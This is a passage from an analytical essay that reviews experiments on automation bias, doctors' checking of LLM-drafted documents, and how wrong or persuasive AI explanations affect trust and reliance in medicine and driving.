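In the first experiment, 105 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. The doctors read that an AI had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug, with 30 patients in each class. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless, because in both classes 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

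The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients in the high-sensitivity class and 56% of those in the low-sensitivity class. Afterwards they rated how well it worked from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both classes, the difference between 70% and 20%. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the high-sensitivity class and 51 for the low-sensitivity class.

The doctors' choices may have helped to hide the error from them. At those rates of treatment, a doctor would see about 19 of the 30 high-sensitivity patients recover but only about 14 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients. This difference seems to confirm the AI's classification, but it exists only because the doctor treated fewer low-sensitivity patients. To detect the error, she would have to compare only the treated patients in each class and notice that 70% recovered in both.

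In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether they took it or not. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients classified as high-sensitivity and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both. They mistakenly trusted the classification and believed that the drug worked.

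The players in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues learned where their AI assistant failed, but they could clearly tell when they had made a mistake. A single patient's recovery is much weaker evidence of whether a decision was right, because some people recover without treatment and others don't recover with it.

Vinas and colleagues did not include a group that received a human's classification or a group that received none, so they can't say how much of the effect is due to AI. They had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using a classification they did not explicitly attribute to AI, which again suggests that people trust classifications in general. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes towards AI nor their opinion of this AI's reliability had a significant effect on how they used the drug.

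The set-up was artificial, since real doctors know their patients' histories and choose between more than two options. Vinas and colleagues recruited the participants through an online survey platform and relied on them to report their profession truthfully. They also gave no hint that the AI was unproven, and they think doctors might have taken the contrary evidence more seriously if told the system was experimental.

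Even so, the experiments give reason to doubt the weakest form of the requirement, which lets makers release a system first and watch for trouble. If doctors are poor at noticing when a system is wrong, a lack of complaints from them is not evidence that it works. Somebody has to collect the outcomes and make the comparison that the doctors in these experiments failed to make.

### Errors in documents that doctors sign

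In the experiments so far, researchers chose the errors, and the patients were invented or came from an archive. Hospitals also use LLMs to draft documents about real patients, which a doctor then corrects and signs. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of this arrangement in a children's emergency department, in which the errors were the LLM's own. The trial's researchers, who posted it as a preprint on medRxiv, randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge papers either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an LLM. The analysis covered 117 of the children, including 58 with LLM drafts.

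Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but they caught one kind of error much more often than another. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the records, an error acceptance rate of 18%. They corrected only 6 of the 22 medical abbreviations that the model had spelled out wrongly, an error acceptance rate of 73%. The combined rate was 45%, which is not representative of either kind of error.

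The difference makes sense because an invented symptom stands out to a doctor who has just examined the child, while a misread abbreviation appears where the doctor expects a medical term and may look plausible. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve).

None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that reviewers considered seriously consequential, and families understood the papers equally well in both groups. The errors that got through therefore did no obvious harm, but the sample is too small for this to be very reassuring. Even with no serious discrepancies in the 58 AI-assisted documents, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The trial also took place in a single hospital department and did not follow the children's health over the long term.

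Missing information may be harder to catch than wrong information, because there is nothing on the page to question. *CARE* (2026) presents a tool that compares an AI-written summary with the original medical record and flags sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. In a small test, three clinicians reviewed 25 documents each. Without the flags, they found 50.4% of the important omissions. All three were co-authors and knew they were looking for omissions, so a busy doctor might well find fewer.

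Doctors could catch more errors by checking every draft against the full record, but then the draft would save them little time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot trial of LLM drafts with 17 physicians at Kyoto University Hospital. Those who reviewed and edited the drafts finished a discharge summary about a minute sooner on average than those who wrote their own, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that buys such a system to save time is likely to press its doctors to check faster. A doctor's signature may settle who is legally to blame for a mistake, but it isn't evidence that anyone checked the draft for mistakes.

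### Training and design instead of testing

A maker could accept all of these findings and still see no need to test its own system on users. It could argue that teaching doctors about AI errors and designing the display to prevent over-reliance are enough before release.

Training is the most popular proposal, and the trial by Qazi and colleagues is the best evidence that it isn't enough. Doctors in both groups had taken a 20-hour course on critically evaluating AI output, and they still did much worse when the output was wrong. The course may have helped, since untrained doctors might have done even worse. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to show the same errors to trained and untrained doctors.

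Much research on training lacks that comparison. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, for instance, 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a case before and after gaining access to a chatbot. Their diagnoses improved with the chatbot, but this doesn't show that the lecture would protect them from a wrong answer.

Experience may protect doctors from wrong AI advice better than a course does. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, published by Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a *Nature Medicine* study led by Orson Xu. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to its mistakes more often.

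This result is much more encouraging than the one from Pakistan, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. The physicians in Xu's study were judging skin conditions, while those in Pakistan were working through written cases under time pressure. The maker of a new diagnostic tool could cite whichever study suited it, but would have to test some of its own users to learn which result applied to them.

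Xu and colleagues found that physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement became noticeably more likely to defer to it. A simple countermeasure is to hide the AI's answer until the doctor has entered her own. With the X-ray program, she would first record "collapse" or "no collapse", and any disagreement with the AI would prompt a second look.

Deferring to the AI helps when it is right and the doctor is wrong, so hiding its answer until the doctor enters a diagnosis could protect some patients and harm others. Making a diagnosis first also takes time, and a tired doctor may enter a hasty guess just to see the AI's answer. Whether the change helps overall depends on how often the AI and the doctor are each right, and on what doctors do when they disagree with the AI.

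Gaube and colleagues suggested a milder version, in which doctors see AI advice only when they request it. People tend to give less weight to others' advice when they can choose whether to receive it. Optional advice may therefore be safer than automatic advice, but the doctors in Pakistan had this choice and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

The wording of the advice can matter too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam et al., 2022) tested this with clinicians and members of the public, who read descriptions of mental health emergencies and chose between calling for medical help and calling the police. The AI was biased towards calling the police when the person in crisis was an African American or Muslim man. When it recommended what to do, both groups adopted its bias. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their choices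 stayed as unbiased as they had been without AI.

The experiment tested one kind of error, a bias against certain groups, and its participants made unbiased choices on their own. It therefore may not support a general rule that medical AI should describe and never recommend. In tasks where people do badly without help, a flag that is easy to disregard might also lead them to disregard correct warnings.

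The closest thing to a direct test of a remedy is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind the Pakistani trial. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases with optional recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw two cues meant to direct their doubt to the recommendations that warranted it. The first cue was ChatGPT's overall accuracy on benchmark tests. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three LLMs from different model families.

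Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be anywhere from barely noticeable to very large. The traffic-light cues mark which recommendations to doubt, which addresses the worry that a general warning would make doctors equally sceptical of all advice. The result does not show that the cues recovered half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because the two trials used different models and made different comparisons. The earlier trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, while both groups in this one received the same errors.

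The overall score also combines cases with sound recommendations and cases with flawed ones, so the cues might have raised it by helping doctors reject errors, by giving them the confidence to accept good advice, or both. Because the doctors saw the two cues together, the result doesn't show which of them helped. The benchmark figure on its own might even mislead, since exam scores were poor predictors of what people achieved with chatbots in the study by Bean and colleagues.

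The traffic light is also an AI output, and it can be wrong. Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 errors. The light turns red for 80 of them and green for the other 20, because the three rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT. If doctors accepted half of all the errors without the light, they accepted 50. With the light, they might accept only 8 of the 80 red ones but 19 of the 20 green ones, for a total of 27. That is far fewer, but doctors now accept nearly all of the errors that the light misses. If the light caught only 40 errors, doctors would accept 4 red ones and 57 green ones at the same rates, for a total of 61, which is more than without the light.

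In *CARE*, a tool that flags omissions in summaries raised clinicians' coverage of important omissions from 50.4% to 79.0%. Much of this gain came from the flags themselves, as the share that clinicians highlighted on their own rose by only 9.9 points, which could be chance. The test did not record whether clinicians accepted each flag, and no clinician scored the final edited summaries. So the tool found omissions that the clinicians would have overlooked, but we don't know how much it improved the summaries.

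If one team has shown that a traffic light helps, the makers of another AI system could reasonably copy it without repeating the trial, provided that their system has the same kind of users and errors and their light is equally good at spotting those errors. The hypothetical X-ray program differs on every count. Its users would be emergency doctors looking at images, and its light would have to recognise missed collapsed lungs. A published trial gives its makers good reason to try the light and may allow them to run a smaller test of their own. They would still have to show doctors some missed collapsed lungs with a green light beside them, and count how many patients the doctors would send home.

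## Wrong explanations of correct actions

In the trials with clinicians, the AI's advice was wrong. An AI system can also explain a correct output wrongly, as when a car brakes at the right moment but announces the wrong reason. The wrong explanation can still cause harm later, because users draw on explanations when they decide whether to rely on the system again, and some use them to learn the task themselves.

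### How an explanation can be wrong

A car's explanation can be wrong about what the car is doing, such as describing a merge when the car is only slowing down, or about why, such as citing a cyclist when the car is braking for a pedestrian. Passengers can check both against what they see and feel.

Some explanations fit everything the user can see and are still false. Suppose the hypothetical X-ray program correctly reports a collapsed lung and highlights the edge of the lung, where a radiologist would look, but it was actually responding to a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The highlighting is plausible but unfaithful, because the lung's edge did not influence the output.

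If the program highlighted the drain instead, the explanation would be faithful, even though the program's reason was bad. It would help the doctor by warning her that the program may miss a collapsed lung that nobody has treated yet. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe such an explanation as right about the model but wrong about the task. A reviewer who judged explanations only by whether they made medical sense would reject this one and approve the false one.

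An explanation can also mislead by leaving things out. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a car maker that blames a crash on poor road conditions and doesn't mention that the car braked late. They also warn of unstable explanations, which change between runs even though the model and data stay the same. If two explanations conflict, at least one is incomplete, and the user has no way to tell which.

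Outputs and explanations can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. In this example, a pedestrian steps into the road and the car ought to brake:

| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right output** | The car brakes and announces "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing" | The car brakes and announces "Braking, a cyclist is crossing" |
| **Wrong output** | The car swerves and announces "Swerving, a pedestrian is crossing" | The car swerves and announces "Braking, a cyclist is crossing" |

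The experiments below concern the top right cell, where the output is correct but the explanation is wrong. Explanations that make a wrong output more convincing are a separate danger.

### A car that drives well and explains badly

Kaufman and colleagues, who made the claim about safe and ethical deployment, kept a simulated car's driving constant and changed only its explanations. They built 27 scenarios, from parallel parking to a pedestrian jumping into the road, and each of the 232 participants watched nine of them in three versions. In the first version, the car correctly stated what it was doing and why, in speech and on a dashboard display. In the second, it stated the right action but the wrong reason, and in the third, it stated both incorrectly. The researchers later dropped three scenarios because the car had broken a traffic rule or driven imperfectly in them, leaving 24.

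After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rather rely on it in that situation or take control themselves. The averages were:

| | Right explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Choice to rely on the car | 3.65 | 2.43 | 1.60 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
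| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The researchers converted participants' yes-or-no answers about relying on the car to the same scale. The converted scores mean that participants chose the car about 37% of the time when its explanations were right, 24% when only the reason was wrong, and 16% when both parts of the explanation were wrong. Most participants wanted to drive themselves even when the car made no mistakes.

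The effect of a wrong announcement also depended on its content. Among the videos in which the car announced a wrong action, Kaufman and colleagues compared announcements that would have led to a crash if the car had acted on them with those that would have led to an error such as a wrong turn. The dangerous announcements lowered confidence in the driving and satisfaction with the explanation by nearly half a point more than the others did. They may also have lowered comfort more, though that difference could be chance. They had no clear effect on the choice to rely on the car, which was already close to the bottom of the scale.

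Participants also rated how risky each situation was and how hard it would be to drive in. In riskier situations, they were less comfortable with the car and less willing to rely on it, whatever it announced. They were more willing to rely on it in difficult situations, perhaps because they doubted that they could do better themselves. A wrong reason reduced comfort more in difficult situations and less in risky ones, where comfort was already lower. These opposite effects of risk and difficulty are somewhat uncertain, because the situations rated as risky were mostly also rated as difficult, and 24 scenarios are not many for separating the two.

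By the end, each participant had heard 18 wrong explanations in 27 videos, yet their general trust in self-driving cars had not changed. The only difference was that they felt they understood such cars' decisions less well. Perhaps they blamed the car in the video and not the technology. A company that surveyed passengers' general trust before and after a trial could have missed the effect completely.

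The proportion of wrong explanations is also a reason not to apply the ratings directly to a real service, since no company would knowingly release a car that explained itself wrongly two times out of three. Participants saw each scene three times with different announcements, which made the mistakes easy to notice and may have suggested that their task was to judge the announcements. When asked afterwards what had influenced their choices, they ranked the accuracy of the explanations above the car's driving ability. But the driving was the same in every version, so it could not have been a reason to rate one version below another.

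The sample was young, with an average age of 23.6, and almost three-quarters female. Participants also stated their preferences at a screen, without a steering wheel they could use to take control.

The experiment had no version without explanations, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues made that comparison in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, but for the much less serious task of guessing whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants received "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful, and others received none. Fewer of those with bogus explanations followed the AI. People can therefore rely less on a system that gives bad explanations than on one that gives none, at least when they have their own opinions about the answer.

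### Whether the loss of confidence was a mistake

Wrong explanations lowered confidence in the driving, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the car drove equally well in every version. But a passenger who loses confidence this way may be reasoning well. She has watched the car for 30 seconds at most, which tells her little about how it would drive on another street. The announcement is evidence of how the car's software has interpreted the scene, which she can't observe directly. Software that misclassifies a pedestrian as a cyclist may overestimate how fast the person will move.

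A hypothetical example shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose that 10 in every 100 cars have a fault in perception, the software that recognises objects around the car. Cars with the fault name the wrong road user in 30% of their announcements, compared with 3% for cars without it, whose mistakes come only from errors in the announcement software. If each car makes one announcement, we would expect about three wrong ones from the cars with the fault and about three from the rest. A passenger who hears a wrong announcement should therefore raise her estimate that the car has a perception fault from 10% to about 50%.

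How much she should conclude depends on how the car produces its announcements. In Motional's test car, the planner reaches its decision through the same concepts that the CW-Net module displays, so if the module displays a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, the mistake is part of the driving decision. Another car might use a separate language model to write announcements from camera footage without any access to the planner, and that model's mistakes would reveal very little about the driving. If a pedestrian were crossing and both cars announced "Braking, a cyclist is crossing", the announcement would faithfully reflect a perception fault in the first car, but in the second the decision to brake would be sound and only the announcement would be wrong.

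The researchers wrote the announcements in the experiment themselves, so the announcements' accuracy had no real connection to the car's driving. Participants didn't know, as the researchers did, that the driving was sound. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that linking how well a car explains its actions to how well it drives may be "an intuitive and correct assumption".

Participants' confidence fell further when the car also misstated its action, which is harder to justify as a judgement about perception. If a car announces a merge while slowing down, its announcement system doesn't match its controls. Participants may have worried that the car would then do what it had announced, which would explain why they lost more confidence when the announced manoeuvre would have caused a crash.

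Whether a car's driving and explanation systems are connected affects how its maker should deal with faulty explanations. Kaufman and colleagues suggest a separate indicator for each system, so that a passenger can see that the car is driving properly even when its explanations are faulty. They add that this could mislead people if the systems are connected. In a car like Motional's, where they are, a reassuring indicator would lead the passenger to dismiss a justified doubt.

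### When lost reliance costs safety

A passenger in a driverless taxi usually can't take over, so a wrong explanation of good driving mostly hurts the company's business, because she may not book another ride. Whether that makes anyone less safe depends on whether the taxi is safer than the way she travels instead. The explanation can also put her in immediate danger if it frightens her enough to stop the car or climb out in traffic.

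The risk is more direct in a car that drives itself but has a person ready to take the wheel. Kaufman and colleagues warn that wrong explanations might lead people in such cars to take over at bad moments, although they did not test this. Their results also can't be used to estimate a takeover rate, because participants said whether they would prefer to drive in a given situation, which is different from taking the wheel halfway through a manoeuvre.

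A needless takeover is dangerous if the person is more likely to crash than the car is. Suppose 1,000 wrong announcements lead to 200 extra takeovers, and people who grab the wheel mid-manoeuvre crash 1% of the time. If the car would have crashed in only 0.1% of those situations, the takeovers cause about two additional crashes. But if the announcements were wrong because the car had misjudged the scene, and it would have crashed 3% of the time, the same takeovers prevent about four crashes. To tell which case applies, the maker has to know both how people respond to a wrong explanation and what caused it.

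Outside driving, Martens and colleagues describe misplaced distrust mainly as a barrier to adoption. In their example, a credit officer can't make sense of the explanations he receives, so he ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending, and the bank loses money. In a hospital, the same reaction would make patients less safe, because they would lose the benefit of correct advice.

### Correct advice that people reject

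He, Ying and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in medicine, in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Titration means adjusting a dose step by step. Their AI system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten factors it calculates mattered most, such as earlier doses and blood glucose readings.

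Eight clinicians, four junior and four more experienced, chose doses for 40 patients. Working alone, they differed from an expert panel's dose by 1.14 units on average. They differed by 1.01 units when they saw the AI's recommended dose, and by 0.89 when they also saw its explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation could be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 when working alone to 7.79 with the recommended dose and 8.49 with the explanation as well.

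For 10 cases, He and colleagues replaced the explanations with faulty ones without telling the clinicians, but the recommended doses still came from the working model. They made the faulty explanations by randomly shuffling the factors and their effects, and experts checked that none made medical sense by chance. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, and junior clinicians were especially vulnerable.

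This is weak evidence that a wrong explanation can undo the benefit of a sound recommendation. He and colleagues do not quantify the reversal in their text, and eight clinicians with 10 cases would not support a precise figure anyway. All the clinicians also went through the conditions in the same order. The measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so it could fall because of worse doses, lower confidence, or both. Lower confidence is a sensible response to a nonsensical explanation, and it would harm the patient only if it led to a worse dose.

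The same research includes an explanation error from an early version of the system. A patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3, and his blood glucose after lunch then rose from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre. That suggests he needed more insulin, but the explanation listed it as a reason to give less. Experts who reviewed 40 cases judged only 52.5% of the listed items correct on the factor, the direction of its effect and the size of that effect. After He and colleagues built medical rules into the method, the share rose to 74.3%.

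The improvement could hide flaws in the model's reasoning. The researchers applied the medical rules to the method that generates explanations, not to the model that chooses the doses. If the model had lowered a dose for a bad reason, the rules could replace a faithful explanation with a more plausible but unfaithful one. That explanation would pass the experts' review because they were checking whether explanations agreed with medical knowledge.

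A larger experiment shows more clearly that wrong explanations can make people reject correct advice. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people online to sort photographs of buildings into three styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. A quarter worked without help. The others received advice from GPT-4o, either alone or with a correct or incorrect explanation. The advice was always right. The incorrect explanations pointed to features visible in the photograph but used them to describe the wrong style.

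People working with the AI performed worse when its explanations were incorrect, even though its advice was always correct. Every mistake in these groups therefore meant that a participant had overruled a correct answer. Participants could open a description of the three styles at any point. Some may have compared it with the explanation, seen that the explanation matched a different style from the one the AI had named, and trusted the explanation over the answer.

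This experiment observed behaviour, whereas the driving study collected ratings, and it supports the premise that wrong explanations affect people separately from wrong outputs. But only a few pence per photograph was at stake, and the participants knew little about architecture. The experiment can't rule out that an experienced doctor with a firm view of the right dose would ignore a bad explanation.

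### What people learn from a wrong explanation

Spitzer and colleagues then asked everyone to classify six more buildings without the AI. Incorrect explanations left people worse at the task and at describing what distinguishes the three styles, so participants had apparently learned the false descriptions along with the correct answers.

The study took about 15 minutes on average, so it shows that the damage outlasts the advice, but not that it lasts for weeks. In a hospital, the exposure would be far longer. A trainee who reads X-rays with a program that is nearly always right, but justifies its answers with the wrong signs, might learn to look for those signs. She would seem to be doing well as long as the program worked. When it failed, she would be a poor backup because she had learned the wrong signs, whereas the plant operators Bainbridge described lacked practice.

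An explanation can also leave people with a false picture of the system itself. Baer and colleagues tested how wrong an explanation has to be before this happens. They showed 200 people a series of wavy lines and told them whether a simulated AI had assigned each one to class A or class B. The AI chose class A if one short stretch of the line contained an added peak, and class B if it contained an added dip. Other peaks and dips of similar size made that stretch hard to find, so people needed the explanation, a coloured band marking the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used.

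Some participants saw a band that covered exactly the right stretch, while others saw one shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped that stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

| Share of the band in the right place | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
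|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

With explanations that were 85% correct, people predicted 62.5% of the decisions correctly. That is 6.6 points below the group with perfect explanations, but the confidence interval runs from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so a small error in the explanation may have reduced understanding substantially or not at all. Prediction accuracy was already low at 70% correctness and had little room to fall further at 55%. Understanding may therefore change little with small errors and then drop sharply somewhere between 100% and 70%, although Baer and colleagues could not determine where.

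A maker can't simply adopt 85% as a tolerance for its own product, because the figure describes the position of a coloured band on an abstract line and has no obvious equivalent for a spoken sentence about a cyclist. Baer and colleagues also measured whether people could predict the AI, not whether they relied on it appropriately. The study is more useful as a warning against two assumptions. The first is that a more accurate explanation will always be better understood. Even with perfect explanations, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions, and many of the others did little better than guessing. The second is that users can reliably say whether they understand. In the groups with the worst explanations, well over a third said they understood, although hardly anyone could predict what the AI would do.

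### Why passengers notice and other users often don't

To catch a wrong explanation, a user needs to see the relevant facts, know enough to interpret them and have time to compare them with the explanation. A passenger who hears about a cyclist but sees a pedestrian can spot the error within a second or two. Kaufman and colleagues chose driving partly because ordinary people can judge a car's explanations without special training.

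An earlier bird-identification study shows how much harder this is when the user lacks the knowledge. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (XAI means explainable AI), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify 12 birds from photographs, both before and after seeing an AI's suggestion and its explanation. The suggestion and the explanation could each be right or wrong, and each of the four combinations appeared with three birds. The researchers took the mistakes from the output of real models.

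In one case, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the three pictures it displayed as the most similar were of a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. An experienced birdwatcher would see that none of them was a Nashville warbler, but a beginner would not, because the pictures had no species labels. According to Baer and colleagues' summary of the results, incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. The junior clinicians in the insulin study were also the most vulnerable, but there were only four of them, so this could be a coincidence.

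People can miss a wrong explanation even when spotting it takes no specialist knowledge. In *Explanations Considered Harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave participants logic puzzles with accurate advice and misleading explanations, and found that the explanations still influenced them. They call this the "XAI halo effect", after the psychological tendency to judge something more favourably overall because of one good quality. Here, the accurate advice seems to have made the explanations more credible. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, by contrast, bad explanations made good driving seem worse. The results may differ because passengers could see the mistake immediately, while checking a logic puzzle takes effort.

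The results from driving therefore don't carry over to safety-critical systems in general. The likely harm when people notice a wrong explanation is that they stop relying on a system that works, but if they miss the error, they may learn something false or give up a correct answer. The makers of the X-ray program could not use ratings of a simulated car by people without medical training to predict which of these would happen to emergency doctors.

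Even experts cannot detect some unfaithful explanations by looking at them. If the X-ray program highlights the edge of a collapsed lung but was responding to the chest drain, a radiologist will see the collapse and agree. To find the problem, the developers have to examine the model. They could edit the drain out of the image and check whether the program still reports a collapse. Baer and colleagues call this method perturbation analysis and note that its results can depend on how the image is altered. A user trial would not reveal the problem if the test images all came from patients who already had a drain. The doctors would rate the explanations highly, and the first sign of the problem might be a missed collapse in an untreated patient.

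## Convincing explanations of wrong outputs

Suppose the hypothetical X-ray program reports "no collapse found" for a patient whose lung has collapsed. Many people expect an explanation to help, because a doctor who can see the program's reasons should be able to tell when they are bad. The FDA has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible for this purpose, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

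An explanation works as a safeguard only if it reveals the fault and the doctor notices it, understands what it means and overrules the program. In a hypothetical example, the program makes 100 errors that doctors would accept without an explanation. The explanation reveals the fault in 70 of them. Doctors notice it in 42 cases, understand it in 28 and overrule the program in 21. The explanation therefore prevents only about a fifth of the mistakes, although no single step fails more than 40% of the time.

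An explanation can also persuade a doctor to accept an error she would otherwise have rejected. If doctors would have rejected another 50 errors without an explanation, but convincing explanations lead them to accept 25 of those, the explanations do more harm than good.

### A fault in plain view

The best-known test of this safeguard is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a *JAMA* study of biased AI predictions. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were about 73% accurate.

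Some of the AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

With the standard model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. With the biased models, it fell by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps did not significantly reduce the loss, even though they revealed the fault. The heatmaps for the model that was responding to age highlighted bone instead of lung, because bones lose density as people get older.

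The safeguard must therefore have failed at a later step, though the results don't show which one. Some clinicians may have ignored the heatmap, while others may have seen the highlighted bones and still thought pneumonia likely. Jabbour suspects that clinicians didn't understand the heatmaps. A heatmap marks a place on the image but doesn't explain why the model used it. A clinician can conclude from a highlighted collarbone that the model is estimating the patient's age only if they know that bone density indicates age and that a model might use it.

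When an AI system is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, so the small gain from heatmaps with the standard model isn't evidence that heatmaps help people catch errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judging whether tutors had responded well to students did modestly better with AI explanations, but in most conditions they still did worse than the AI alone.

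People can miss a bad reason in a written explanation, even though stating it outright should make it easier to understand. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read chains of reasoning with planted errors. Omissions were the hardest to spot. Participants missed the error and also reported high trust in the model or agreement with its answer in 27.5% of the trials with an omission, compared with 14.5% of the trials with a contradiction. For example, a written explanation for "no collapse found" could be accurate in every sentence but fail to mention the top of the left lung.

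### Text that persuades

Researchers worried about misleading explanations before LLMs wrote most of them. In a 2024 logic-puzzle experiment by Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, misleading explanations influenced people, although the advice itself was accurate. LLMs make this problem more serious because they can produce a fluent argument for any answer, including a wrong one.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter got no explanation for the prediction, and the rest read one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

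The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they read none. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

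It would explain why accuracy didn't improve. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, they gain seven correct decisions per 100 and lose three. For their accuracy to stay the same, reliance has to rise more than twice as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. Alternatively, accuracy may have improved slightly, but the experiment was too small to detect it.

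These participants had little chance of catching an error, since nothing in the explanation could tell them whether the student had really passed. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose a task that was hard to check for a different reason. They gave people with a high-school education difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

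| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures look more favorable to explanations. Seeing the full reasoning made people accept many more correct answers and hardly changed how often they accepted wrong ones. Explanations were still a poor safeguard against errors, because people accepted about half of the wrong answers. Showing arguments on both sides looks the most promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily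 be due to chance.

People were also poor judges of the explanations. They rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer more often than any other explanation, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they judged correctly 67% of the time. A maker that chose the explanation that users rated most helpful could therefore choose the most misleading one.

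Doctors respond similarly to citations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers, rated whether the cited sources supported them and gave final answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

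Physicians were misled mostly by wrong answers that looked well supported. When a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Apparent support also helped physicians correct their own mistakes. When they were wrong at first and CORA was right, they adopted its advice in 77% of cases with apparent support, compared with 34% without it.

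These comparisons involve few cases, and the physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive. Someone already inclined to accept an answer may read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the physicians were checking the AI's evidence, as the safeguard requires, rather than simply deferring to the AI. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, checking it gave them a reason to abandon the correct answer.

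### The cost of checking

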